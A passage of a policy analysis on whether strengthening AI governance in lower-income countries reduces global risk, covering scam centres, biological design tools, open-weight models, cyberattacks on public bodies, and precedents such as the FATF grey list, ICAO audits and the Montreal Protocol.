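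This approach is limited because the gangs have so many alternatives. Lucente notes that 122 of the 182 countries in Transparency International's corruption index scored below 50 out of 100. Strengthening a few likely destinations would help only if the gangs found the others less convenient, perhaps because of language, transport or distance from existing networks.

International police operations can help countries with limited resources enforce their laws. In an INTERPOL-coordinated operation in 16 African countries, police made 651 arrests and recovered $4.3 million, but the number of arrests doesn't measure how much fraud the operation prevented.

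Action against scam centres depends little on AI legislation, because fraud, trafficking and unlawful detention are already crimes in the countries that host the centres. An AI law like Vietnam's might give prosecutors another charge, but police would still have to enter the centres. Foreign companies can act without the host country. In October 2025, for instance, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink satellite internet kits near suspected scam centres in Myanmar.

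### Biological design tools

Some specialised AI tools help scientists design proteins or predict how biological molecules behave. They are useful for developing medicines and vaccines, but a few could also help someone build a biological weapon. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (Adan, 2023) argues that if a single country failed to prevent the publication of such a tool, people in every other country might be able to use it.

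This is close to a weakest-link problem, in which perfect governance in half of the world's countries would achieve little. Adan adds that these tools need comparatively little compute, so many countries may already have the resources to build harmful ones. Even a university without the large data centre needed for frontier training could therefore be relevant to this risk.

But Adan's example is hypothetical, and it doesn't show that the country would be poor. The best-known biological design tools come from laboratories in the United States, Europe and China. When the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, published its genetic model Evo 2 in 2025, it left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. That decision, made in a rich country, affected the risk in every other country.

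A government could stop a dangerous publication only if it knew about the tool before its release, had experts who could judge the danger, and had the legal power to intervene. Very few governments meet these conditions. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which covers 195 countries, found that 94% had no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for harm as well as good. Only about a dozen countries had any oversight, far fewer than the number of high-income countries, so most rich countries had the same gap as most poor ones.

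Rules on DNA synthesis provide a second line of defence. Several companies manufacture DNA to order, and screening means checking both the requested sequence and the customer before filling the order. It limits what someone can do with a dangerous design even after its publication. Few governments require it:

| Jurisdiction | Approach to synthesis screening |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen; in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it |
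| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance, published in 2024 |
| European Union | The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 |

Much of the screening of gene synthesis orders is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen orders and have long claimed to represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. If so, governments could cover much of the world's supply by making screening compulsory in the few countries where the large suppliers are based. Most low-income countries have no such suppliers, so even a perfect synthesis law there would cover almost no sales.

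Local capacity still matters for laboratory security, disease surveillance and supervision of research. A low-income country with a high-containment laboratory could have a serious accident that did not involve AI. But restraint by publishers and screening by suppliers, the two controls that bear most directly on AI-designed biology, depend mostly on richer countries.

### Open-weight models

A developer can close the account of someone who misuses a chatbot on its servers. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can't see how people use their copies or take those copies back, and users can train the model further to weaken its safeguards. Safeguards that work well on the company's website may therefore offer little protection in an open-weight model.

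How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old and describe general capability, so the current gap for cyber attacks or biology could be quite different. But if either is roughly right, a dangerous capability that appears in a closed model could become available without effective safeguards within a year.

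Running the largest open-weight models takes several advanced chips, which most people who download them would have to rent. A cloud provider that checks its customers could notice some misuse, even if the customer is in a country with no AI regulator. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, so no cloud provider is in a position to notice misuse.

Developers, most of them in the United States or China, decide whether to release open-weight models, so the image of a bucket with a hole in one country doesn't fit these models. Once a developer publishes a dangerous model, every country is exposed at once, including those with excellent regulators, and better governance in Malawi would not reverse the release.

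Even a short delay in releasing an open-weight model can prevent far more misuse than a large improvement in policing in one small country. As an invented example, suppose people would misuse a new open-weight model 500 times a year, five of them in one weakly governed country. If better policing there prevented three of the five cases, worldwide misuse would fall by 0.6%. If instead the developer kept the weights private and a rival published an equally capable model three months later, the delay would prevent about 125 cases, though some of those 125 people would find another tool.

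The example also shows the weakness of relying on a single developer's restraint, which protects people only until another developer releases a comparable model. To make the protection last, the governments that host the leading open-weight developers would have to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release.

Developers can also test a model for danger before deciding whether to release it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. They concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" risk threshold. A company testing its own product has an interest in the result, but this kind of test informs the release decision, which matters most.

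After a release, local police can still investigate misuse and preserve evidence for police in other countries, but this is mostly ordinary cybercrime work and has little to do with regulating AI.

### Attacks on public bodies

Poorer countries may be badly exposed to AI-assisted attacks even when they contribute little to the danger. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that weak state institutions and high trust in technology make countries in the Global South more vulnerable. Exposure can also grow quickly. They note that internet access in Myanmar rose from less than 1% of people in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and few governments could build their defences that fast.

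Several AI-assisted attacks on public bodies in LMICs have come to light:

- **Ukraine, July 2025.** The national computer emergency team reported malware in emails to government bodies that used a language model to generate its commands. It linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group.
- **Vietnam, August 2025.** Anthropic reported that a Chinese group had used its Claude model for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese targets, apparently including telecommunications companies and government databases.
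- **Mexico, February 2026.** The security company Gambit reported that an attacker had used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of government data. Some of the bodies it named denied that anyone had breached their systems.

The Ukrainian case shows that these attacks have little to do with the leaky-bucket problem. The alleged attackers were Russian, the open-weight model came from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the malware accessed the model through an American hosting service. Ukraine was only the target, so no Ukrainian AI law could have prevented the model's release, though better defences there could have reduced the damage.

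All three countries are upper-middle-income. Low-income countries aren't necessarily safer, since attacks that nobody detects don't get reported. A ministry without a security team might never learn that it had been breached, let alone that the intruder had used AI. The public reports also don't establish how much AI helped the attackers.

Cyber attacks can be very costly for a small state even without AI. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, cite the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, then an upper-middle-income country. The attack hit more than 20 government agencies, led the government to declare a national emergency, and cost about 2.4% of annual GDP. They argue that investing in security helps a country adopt new technology because people are more willing to use systems they trust.

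### Access to defensive models

AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to selected organisations so that they could secure important software first. The launch partners it named, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, were American, so none was a public body in an LMIC.

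This kind of access can still benefit poorer countries indirectly. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a ministry in Lesotho gets the fix too, provided it uses a supported version and installs the update. The ministry doesn't get this benefit for a tax system that a local contractor built ten years ago, because Microsoft won't examine it.

Direct access alone would not be enough. Suppose a model finds 200 flaws in a ministry's systems and each takes one person two days to repair. A team of three would need 133 working days, more than half a year, to fix them all. In the meantime, the list of flaws would be valuable to attackers. Donors should therefore pay for engineers as well as the model.

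### When a local breach becomes a global one

An attack on a ministry mostly harms the country's own residents. An attack becomes an international problem when the victim is connected to a system that foreigners rely on. In 2016, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent fraudulent payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and stole $81 million. The money came from Bangladesh's own account, but the attack exposed a weakness in how banks around the world authorise payments.

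In 2017, attackers tampered with a popular Ukrainian accounting program to spread the NotPetya malware. The American and British governments identified the attackers as Russian military officers. The malware spread through the networks of multinational companies that did business in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Ukraine was a lower-middle-income country at the time, and one software company's poor security there harmed businesses on several continents.

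NotPetya is an example of weak security in one country causing harm in many others, though the multinationals could also have limited the damage by separating their networks better. It suggests that outsiders who want to reduce global risk should focus on widely used software, payment systems and telecommunications networks in LMICs before ministries that lack an AI policy. Helping an isolated municipal office could still be worthwhile for its residents' sake.

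The four problems depend on local capacity to different degrees:

| Problem | Is local capacity the binding constraint? | What else limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Organised fraud | Partly: often in countries that displaced gangs move to, but less so where officials protect them | Sanctions, seizure of proceeds, action by technology and payment companies |
| Biological design tools | Rarely, because the main publishers and DNA suppliers are in richer countries | Restraint before publication, compulsory synthesis screening |
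| Open-weight models | No for the release; partly for catching people who misuse them | Developers' release decisions and the laws of their home countries |
| Attacks on public bodies | Largely, because someone local must detect intrusions and repair systems | Safer commercial software, access to defensive models |

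## How other global regimes deal with weak members

International rules cover banking, aviation, shipping and the ozone layer, but some governments cannot or will not enforce them. The regimes behind these rules respond in four ways. They publicly list a failing country so that others treat it as risky, inspect its regulators, pay for it to comply, or bypass it and enforce the rules at another point. Most regimes combine at least two of these.

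### Penalise: the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF and its regional partner bodies review each country's laws against 40 recommendations. They also rate 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors bring money laundering cases. A country with poor results usually has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it.

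A government on the grey list has promised to fix its deficiencies by agreed deadlines. The blacklist is for more serious cases. It contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF wants banks to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar, and governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

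A country must complete an action plan and then satisfy a visiting team that its reforms are working before it can leave the grey list. FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024 (allAfrica, *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms*, 2026). The government agreed to improve its bank supervision, its information on who owns companies, and its investigations. FATF judged the plan substantially complete in June 2026 and removed the country on 30 October, after the visit. The Democratic Republic of the Congo left the list the same day, after four years on it.

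Some of these plans add governance capacity. Namibia, which left the list in June 2026, gave its financial intelligence unit more money and staff, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). But a country can stay on the list for reasons outside its control. Syria and Yemen had completed their plans by 2014, and both are still listed because FATF considers it too dangerous to send a team.

The October 2026 removals left 18 jurisdictions on the list. The table sorts them by World Bank income group.

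| Income group | Number | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | Kuwait, British Virgin Islands |
| Upper-middle | 3 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Vietnam |
| Lower-middle | 9 | Angola, Bolivia, Cameroon, Haiti, Kenya, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea |
| Low | 3 | South Sudan, Syria, Yemen |
| Unclassified | 1 | Venezuela |

About two-fifths of the world's economies are high-income, but only two of the 18 on the list are. None of the 18 is among FATF's roughly 40 members, although all belong to its regional partner bodies.

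### What a listing costs

Grey-listing by FATF hurts a country mainly because banks and investors reduce their business with it, since checking its customers is expensive and a mistake could bring a fine at home. They do this even though FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to these customers and discourages them from cutting off whole groups of clients.

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the size of this penalty using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 countries, nearly all of them emerging or developing economies. They used a machine learning technique called lasso to select controls from the many other things that affect capital flows, such as American interest rates and a country's own growth. They found that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of quarterly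 GDP. Unrecorded flows rose only slightly, which suggests that most of the missing money did not move to informal channels.

In a newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated a smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for the same imaginary country. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation, so their estimate covers less than the total cost. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks that have closed a relationship are slow to rebuild it.

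Other research is mixed. Kida and Paetzold cite one study of 38 tax havens that found listing had little systematic effect, and another that found a 7% to 10% drop in the number of payments sent to listed countries. Grey-listing therefore probably hurts many developing economies, but nobody knows by how much.

It is also unclear whether the pain of listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not show a drop in money laundering, and they cite critics who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. In one worrying example, FATF removed Cambodia from the grey list in February 2023, when large scam compounds were already operating there. A government can pass the laws and open the offices that reviewers look for while protecting the people those offices should investigate.

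### Who bears the burden

The poorest countries find FATF's standards especially hard to meet. In October 2026, FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said reviewers had rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in countries the UN classes as least developed as having low effectiveness, according to the Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. When low ratings are this common, they are little help in identifying which governments are not trying.

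FATF responded to this criticism in October 2024 by deciding not to put least developed countries forward for possible listing, normally, unless they posed a significant risk, and to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and places with large financial sectors. Two years later it also agreed to introduce assessments tailored to low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). The new listing criteria apply to a round of reviews that began in late 2025 and will last almost six years, so the list may not change much for some time.

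Much of the problem is in rich countries. *Global Shell Games* describes an experiment in which Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers seeking to set up anonymous companies and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in 182 countries. Firms in tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in the United States and other rich democracies. FATF has never grey-listed the United States, although in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them disclose their true owners to the government.

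FATF does sometimes list rich countries, though. It listed the United Arab Emirates in March 2022 and removed it two years later, after the government had increased investigations and fines. The UAE had money, competent officials and a financial industry to protect, which made it a good target for this kind of pressure. The pressure has worked less well on Vietnam, which had missed all its deadlines by May 2025. FATF has said it will consider next steps if it sees no tangible improvement by February 2027.

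The United States would be hard to penalise in this way even if FATF tried, because few banks could do without access to New York. A list of countries that govern AI badly would have the same problem. Most customers would find it easy to stop buying AI services from a small country but hard to give up American models.

### Inspect: aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, inspects governments. Its auditors check whether a country has aviation laws, a working regulator and trained inspectors, and whether the regulator licenses airlines properly and resolves safety problems. Each national regulator remains responsible for its country's airlines.

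ICAO scores each country by the share of audit questions it answers satisfactorily. The world average has been a little under 70% in recent years, even though this is one of the most successful international safety regimes. If auditors find a deficiency serious enough to suggest that a country cannot properly oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic services, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern".

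The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aircraft. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that ICAO's audits have force because regulators in large aviation markets enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's regulator does not meet ICAO standards. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's, and the European Union has similar rules.

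Thailand shows how this works for a middle-income country. After auditors found serious weaknesses in early 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO published a significant safety concern that June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand in December, which prevented its airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand replaced its regulator, hired British advisers and rechecked its international airlines from scratch. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025.

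Thailand had a strong reason to act because its economy depends on tourists who arrive by air. It also needed help, because auditors identify a shortage of inspectors but don't supply more. A poorer country whose airlines fly only domestic routes would have less to lose from foreign restrictions and might have no money for advisers.

Aviation has advantages that AI lacks. An aircraft flying abroad has to land at an airport, where foreign officials can examine it. Crashes are also hard to hide, so a government and its airlines suffer visibly when oversight fails. If someone in Thailand used a downloaded model to attack a foreign bank, the Thai government might never learn of it, and Thai companies might not lose any business.

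### Pay: the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member state has joined, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries received later deadlines, and since 1991 richer members have paid the extra costs these countries face in complying, through the Multilateral Fund. For example, if a refrigerator factory in India had to replace its equipment to stop using a banned chemical, the fund could pay the difference in cost between doing so and carrying on as before.

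Members agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. An equal share for each of the 147 eligible countries would be about $2.2 million a year, although large manufacturing countries receive much more than small ones. An equal share would be about a seventh of the yearly cost of Rwanda's AI policy, which covers far more than enforcement.

Developing countries had almost completely stopped producing and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by their 2010 deadline under the Montreal Protocol. Worldwide, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances the protocol controls.

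Besides the money, it helped that relatively few companies made the chemicals, substitutes became available, and officials could measure progress in tonnes. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, so a government that refused to join would have lost both the subsidy and its access to supplies.

Even so, there was a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. A study the next year traced 40% to 60% of the increase, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China. China had received a lot of money from the fund and had more enforcement capacity than most developing countries. Emissions fell sharply after the Chinese authorities acted.

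Scientists discovered the breach in air samples from a global network of remote monitoring sites, and measurements in South Korea and Japan then helped them locate the source. They did not have to rely on governments' own reports. Misuse of AI leaves no comparable trace in the air, so a donor paying for AI enforcement would have to rely much more on the recipient's account of what it had done.

### Bypass: flags of convenience and port inspections

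A ship must obey the laws of the country that registers it, called its flag state. Nussbaum cites Panama and Liberia as examples of countries that offer flags of convenience, registering ships owned and operated elsewhere and often demanding less of them. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping capacity.

Income explains little about this. Panama is a high-income country, the Marshall Islands upper-middle-income and Liberia low-income. Companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries, so training officials in Monrovia would do less for the oversight of Liberian ships than one might expect.

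Other countries respond mainly by inspecting foreign ships in their ports. In 1982, 14 European governments signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to coordinate these inspections, which now also cover Canada. When a Liberian tanker docks in Rotterdam, for example, Dutch officials may check its certificates, fire equipment and crew quarters. The group carries out about 17,000 inspections a year and detains the ship in around 4% of them. That means roughly 680 ships a year cannot leave until they are repaired.

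The inspectors also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often they detain each flag's ships. Ships from low-ranked flags face more frequent inspections, which delay them and cost their owners money. This gives registries a reason to be stricter. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list, so ships under a flag of convenience are not necessarily unsafe.

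This works because most valuable cargo must eventually pass through a well-governed port, but it fails for ships that never need to enter one. Hundreds of ageing tankers in the so-called shadow fleet carry Russian and Iranian oil to buyers who do not enforce Western sanctions, and many change flags repeatedly or fly false ones. An AI regime that relied on access to rich markets would probably also miss anyone who did not need that access.

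### A duty on every state

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, takes the most direct approach to weak members. It requires all 193 UN member states, including those that never signed the relevant treaties, to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to make them.

Implementation is uneven. All but a handful of states had submitted at least one report by 2022, but a report can consist mainly of existing laws. The resolution lets states request assistance and invites others to offer it, but did not create an equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. The committee that oversees it does not audit countries as ICAO does or keep a public list of failures. It has few ways to help a government that wants to comply but cannot afford laboratory inspectors, or to pressure one that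 doesn't care.

The resolution already covers someone who uses an AI tool to help make a biological weapon, because it applies regardless of method. But requiring every country to act does not give each one the staff to do so. As the previous section noted, nearly all countries still lacked national oversight of dual-use research 17 years after the resolution.

### Jurisdictional certification for AI

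Trager and colleagues combine several of these methods in a proposal for governing civilian AI. The proposal excludes systems governments build for military or intelligence use. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, governments would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries, and national regulators would deal with companies.

To be certified, a country would have to write the international minimum standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could start with three kinds of licence:

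- for developing and deploying a model that uses more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ operations;
- for companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute;
- for data centres above a set size, such as 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

Before training a large model, a company would tell its national regulator about the data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The company or a third party would assess the risks, and the regulator would have the technical means to check that the project ran on the declared hardware. The thresholds would change as algorithms improved. The suggested threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so it would cover many more models.

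Participating countries would use trade restrictions to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would ban imports of any product with AI from an uncertified country anywhere in its supply chain. For instance, a Vietnamese company that built accounting software on a model trained in an uncertified country could not sell that software in a participating market, even if Vietnam itself was certified. Participating countries could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.

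International penalties often fail because each government would rather leave the burden of imposing them to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions part of the standard, so that a country that did not write them into its own law would lose its certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change the rules. The drawback is that if one important market left, others could follow.

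The IAIO could also monitor companies directly for governments that wanted this, so a country with few specialists could use a shared pool of inspectors. Unlike the grey list, that would help with the capacity problem. The organisation's board would include countries with and without frontier developers. National regulators would do most of the inspecting in the leading AI countries, because those governments fear foreign inspectors might steal secrets.

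*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says in a summary of the plan that it could begin with a few major players, whose trade policies would then give other countries a reason to join.

### Problems with certification

It matters which countries are the first members. If the EU, Brazil and Kenya created the organisation without the United States, the import ban would exclude every product built on an American model, and European companies would lose access to many of the best systems. Few governments would accept that. If the United States, China and the EU all joined, most other countries would have little choice but to follow. Certification is therefore a promising way to extend an agreement between the leading AI powers, but it cannot replace one.

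That agreement is some way off. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements untenable for both Washington and Beijing at present. More broadly, Huw Roberts and colleagues argue in *Global AI governance* (2024) that competition between states, disagreement over priorities and dysfunctional international bodies stand in the way of ambitious new institutions, and that strengthening existing organisations and the coordination between them is more realistic. Trager and colleagues accept part of this, noting that powerful states share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI diverge.

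Import bans are also harder to apply to software than to goods, because anyone can download a model without passing through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trade controls would have to evolve to handle this. A ban could still work against companies that sell openly, because a regulator can ask a bank or a phone maker which models it uses. It would do little against a scammer who has no product to sell.

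The grey list suggests a further danger for LMICs. If the IAIO assessed whether rules worked in practice, as FATF does, and got similar results, most of the poorest countries would fail. They could then lose access to chips and models they need for hospitals and schools, even though they pose almost no risk of training a dangerous model. Matching the test to a country's AI activity would solve this. A country with no developer and no data centre above 1,000 chips would need only a law requiring a licence for either and a way to notice if one appeared. An inspector from the shared pool might be able to check that in a few days.

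Nobody has yet adopted the proposal. The UN's advisory body considered an international AI agency in its 2024 report but did not recommend creating one at that stage. The closest precedent for the export controls was the American plan to cap chip sales to most countries, which the US government dropped in May 2025. That plan favoured close allies and did not depend on how well a country regulated AI companies. The proposal also leaves open how governments could check whether others were keeping an AI agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long 2025 study by Harack, Trager and others, including some of the people behind the proposal, examines that problem.

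### What would carry over to AI

Whether one of these methods would work for AI depends on whether outsiders can see the activity, whether only a few parties handle its inputs, and whether money can buy compliance.

| Activity | Can outsiders see it? | Do inputs pass through few hands? | Can money buy compliance? | Most useful precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Partly: the buildings, but not what runs in them | Yes, chips | Rarely needed, since the developers are rich | Aviation audits |
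| Moving or renting chips | Partly | Yes, at the manufacturer and large cloud companies | Partly, for customs work | Port inspections |
| Misusing downloaded models | Hardly at all | No, once the weights are public | Partly, for police work | None fits well |
| Organised fraud with AI | Compounds yes, small teams no | Partly, through banks and payment companies | Only where officials are willing | The grey list |
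| Making a weapon with a biological design tool | Hardly at all | Yes, for manufactured DNA | Yes, for screening and laboratory security | Port inspections |

Frontier training suits inspection quite well, because a data centre that draws 300 megawatts is easy to find and a regulator can demand records from its operator. But the countries to inspect would mainly be the United States and China. Pressure from foreign markets worked on Thailand because losing that trade would have hurt Thailand more than its trading partners, which is not true of either of these countries.

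The chip supply is the best place to bypass weak members. Inspectors in Rotterdam can check a Liberian ship because the ship needs the port, and the few companies that design, make and host advanced chips could play a similar role for AI. American export rules already reach far beyond the country's borders, though smugglers find ways around them. DNA suppliers offer a comparable checkpoint for biological designs.

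Downloaded models are a much worse fit, because a user needs no port, no further permission and often no special hardware. The nearest thing to a checkpoint is the developer's decision to publish the weights, which comes before any weakly governed country is involved. The grey list could be more useful against fraud, because criminals still need to move their profits through banks. FATF's action plan for Laos, for example, already requires better supervision of casinos and of businesses in special economic zones, where many scam centres have operated. But Cambodia's removal from the list suggests that FATF would need to check whether officials prosecute powerful people, as well as whether the country has the right laws.

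Payment is the method most directly aimed at countries that want to comply but can't. It might not be expensive. Ten specialists in each of 120 countries, at an assumed $50,000 a year each, would cost $60 million a year, less than a fifth of the Multilateral Fund's annual budget. The results would be harder to measure than they are for the Fund, which can pay a factory to stop using a chemical and then count the tonnes eliminated. A donor that paid for AI inspectors would know how many it had funded, but would find it difficult to say what harm they had prevented in a country with no frontier developer and few large data centres.

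## Whether advocacy in lower-income countries reduces global AI risk

A donor who doubts that inspectors would prevent much harm could pay for advocacy instead. Advocates try to persuade governments to adopt rules, bring those governments into international talks, or train people who will later do this work. Advocacy costs much less than running a regulator, but its effect is less direct, because an official has to listen, write a rule and make sure someone enforces it.

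Adan's 2023 essay gives three reasons why rich governments prefer to discuss AI among themselves, and five replies to those reasons. She was addressing the governments that invite participants to these discussions. Adding a seat costs them little, so her replies could be right without showing that a donor should fund advocates in Nairobi or Jakarta.

### How soon other countries will matter

One reason to limit an agreement to a small group of countries is that a few countries host nearly all the leading AI companies. If those countries agreed on responsible policies, they might remove most of the global risk for the time being. Adan replies that capabilities spread as development gets cheaper and technical knowledge becomes public. She argues that a regime that never expands will probably fail, and that countries that feel valued at the start are more likely to stay committed.

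This dispute is about premise 2, and mainly about timing. Finished models have spread quickly, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. The ability to train a frontier model has not spread in the same way, because most of the necessary chips are still in the United States.

How early a country must join also depends on how long its government needs to prepare. Vietnam drafted its AI law in three months but gave companies with older systems 12 to 18 months to comply. Thailand needed more than two years to satisfy international auditors that it could oversee its airlines. A government can wait if a dangerous capability will take ten years to reach its country, but if the capability will arrive in six months, even a government that starts today will be too late, and only the developer's restraint can help. Early inclusion is therefore probably most useful for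 capabilities that take between two and five years to spread.

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of a book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) writes that perhaps the strongest argument for wider involvement is that a regime has to be global to work, as with terrorism and cybersecurity, where bad actors can move or hide their location. But he sees a bigger obstacle in the few private companies that decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A treaty with 193 members that did not regulate those decisions would have little effect on frontier training.

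### Small groups and the rules they export

The other arguments for exclusive talks are that fewer parties reach agreement faster and that their rules can spread later. Adan's examples of such spread are the EU's data protection law, which many countries copied, and a minimum tax on large companies, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries. She replies that leaving countries out creates mistrust, and says two earlier projects, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, "seemingly faltered" for this reason.

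The word "seemingly" is needed because both agreements met decisive opposition inside rich countries. OECD members negotiated the investment agreement from 1995 until 1998, when France withdrew. The anti-counterfeiting agreement set off protests across Europe, and the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39 in 2012. Developing countries objected to their exclusion, which probably helped the campaigners. But even if Brazil and India had taken part from the start, France could still have withdrawn and the European Parliament could still have voted no.

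The minimum tax is better evidence for Adan's point, although she cites it for the other side. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka declined to join the 2021 agreement. African governments then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which voted 125 to 48 in November 2023 to start work on a UN tax convention. The small group had agreed on its rules first and ended up with a rival negotiation. Kenya's refusal made the agreement less universal, but the agreement lost more in January 2025, when President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States, home to many of the companies it was meant to tax.

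AI rules also seem unlikely to spread unaided. Chatham House says that the Brussels effect has yet to materialise in AI, and that many potential imitators have moved away from hard regulation or towards bilateral deals with the United States or China. The number of bills modelled on the EU's AI Act seems to contradict this, but most have not become law. The Latin American bills also leave out thresholds based on training compute and any rule on loss of control.

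That gives advocates a specific task, such as persuading legislators to copy the part that other countries omit. Premise 5 remains in dispute. Both sides eventually want a broad regime but disagree about whether recruiting members early is worth the delay.

### Rival coalitions

Adan also warned that excluded countries might join competing coalitions, citing China's infrastructure lending and an AI study group in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. China has since founded an AI organisation whose members are mostly LMICs. According to theglobal.blog's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), countries unlikely ever to host a frontier developer were offered four models of AI governance within two weeks in July.

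But exclusion does not explain this very well, since Brazil and Kenya both signed the Bletchley Declaration and still joined China's organisation later. Chatham House argues more convincingly that many governments in the Global South put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of regulation. Middle powers also fear losing access to frontier technology, which has made them less keen on strict rules.

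If so, premise 3 is doubtful for these countries, because they keep their rules loose by choice. The supplier's government would have to attach safety conditions to the chips.

Some writers want middle powers to depend less on US and Chinese AI suppliers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which could let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interests. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against trying to match the two leading powers or cutting off useful partnerships. More independence could have mixed effects on safety. It would give a government more bargaining power, but it could also create another developer for the rest of the world to worry about.

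### Voice instead of enforcement

Abungu and colleagues argue that governments in the Global South, from which they exclude China, should care about highly capable AI because their own people are so exposed to it. They expect harsher economic conditions, deadlier wars, more durable authoritarian rule, manipulation and the erosion of local cultures. They also warn that such systems could cause mass death, possibly even human extinction, if they pursue goals that conflict with human values.

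They doubt that these governments could do much at home. If a government blocked a dangerous AI service, people could reach it through a virtual private network, as people in China do to reach banned sites. The government could also try to restrict the computing power that runs the service, but it might not know which data centres to target, and those could well be abroad. As of December 2024, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. Brazil's data protection authority came close in July of that year, when it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to changes.

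Abungu and colleagues recommend three steps instead:

- appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically;
- write its risks into national and regional policies, and eventually into laws;
- form coalitions to put pressure on the leading companies and on Western governments.

This is an argument for advocacy, but it fits poorly with the leaky-bucket problem. If domestic controls achieve little even in a capable state, premise 4 could be true without much reduction in risk. The third step is the most promising because it targets the people who decide how to build and release frontier models. A coalition of 50 governments would have a kind of authority that a Washington think tank lacks, but it would succeed only if the companies or their home governments changed course.

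### What votes have achieved in other treaties

Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, and Podar (2025), in *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters*, thinks they could help build a more pluralistic international regime. He points to the convening role countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have played elsewhere, including on the Cartagena Protocol.

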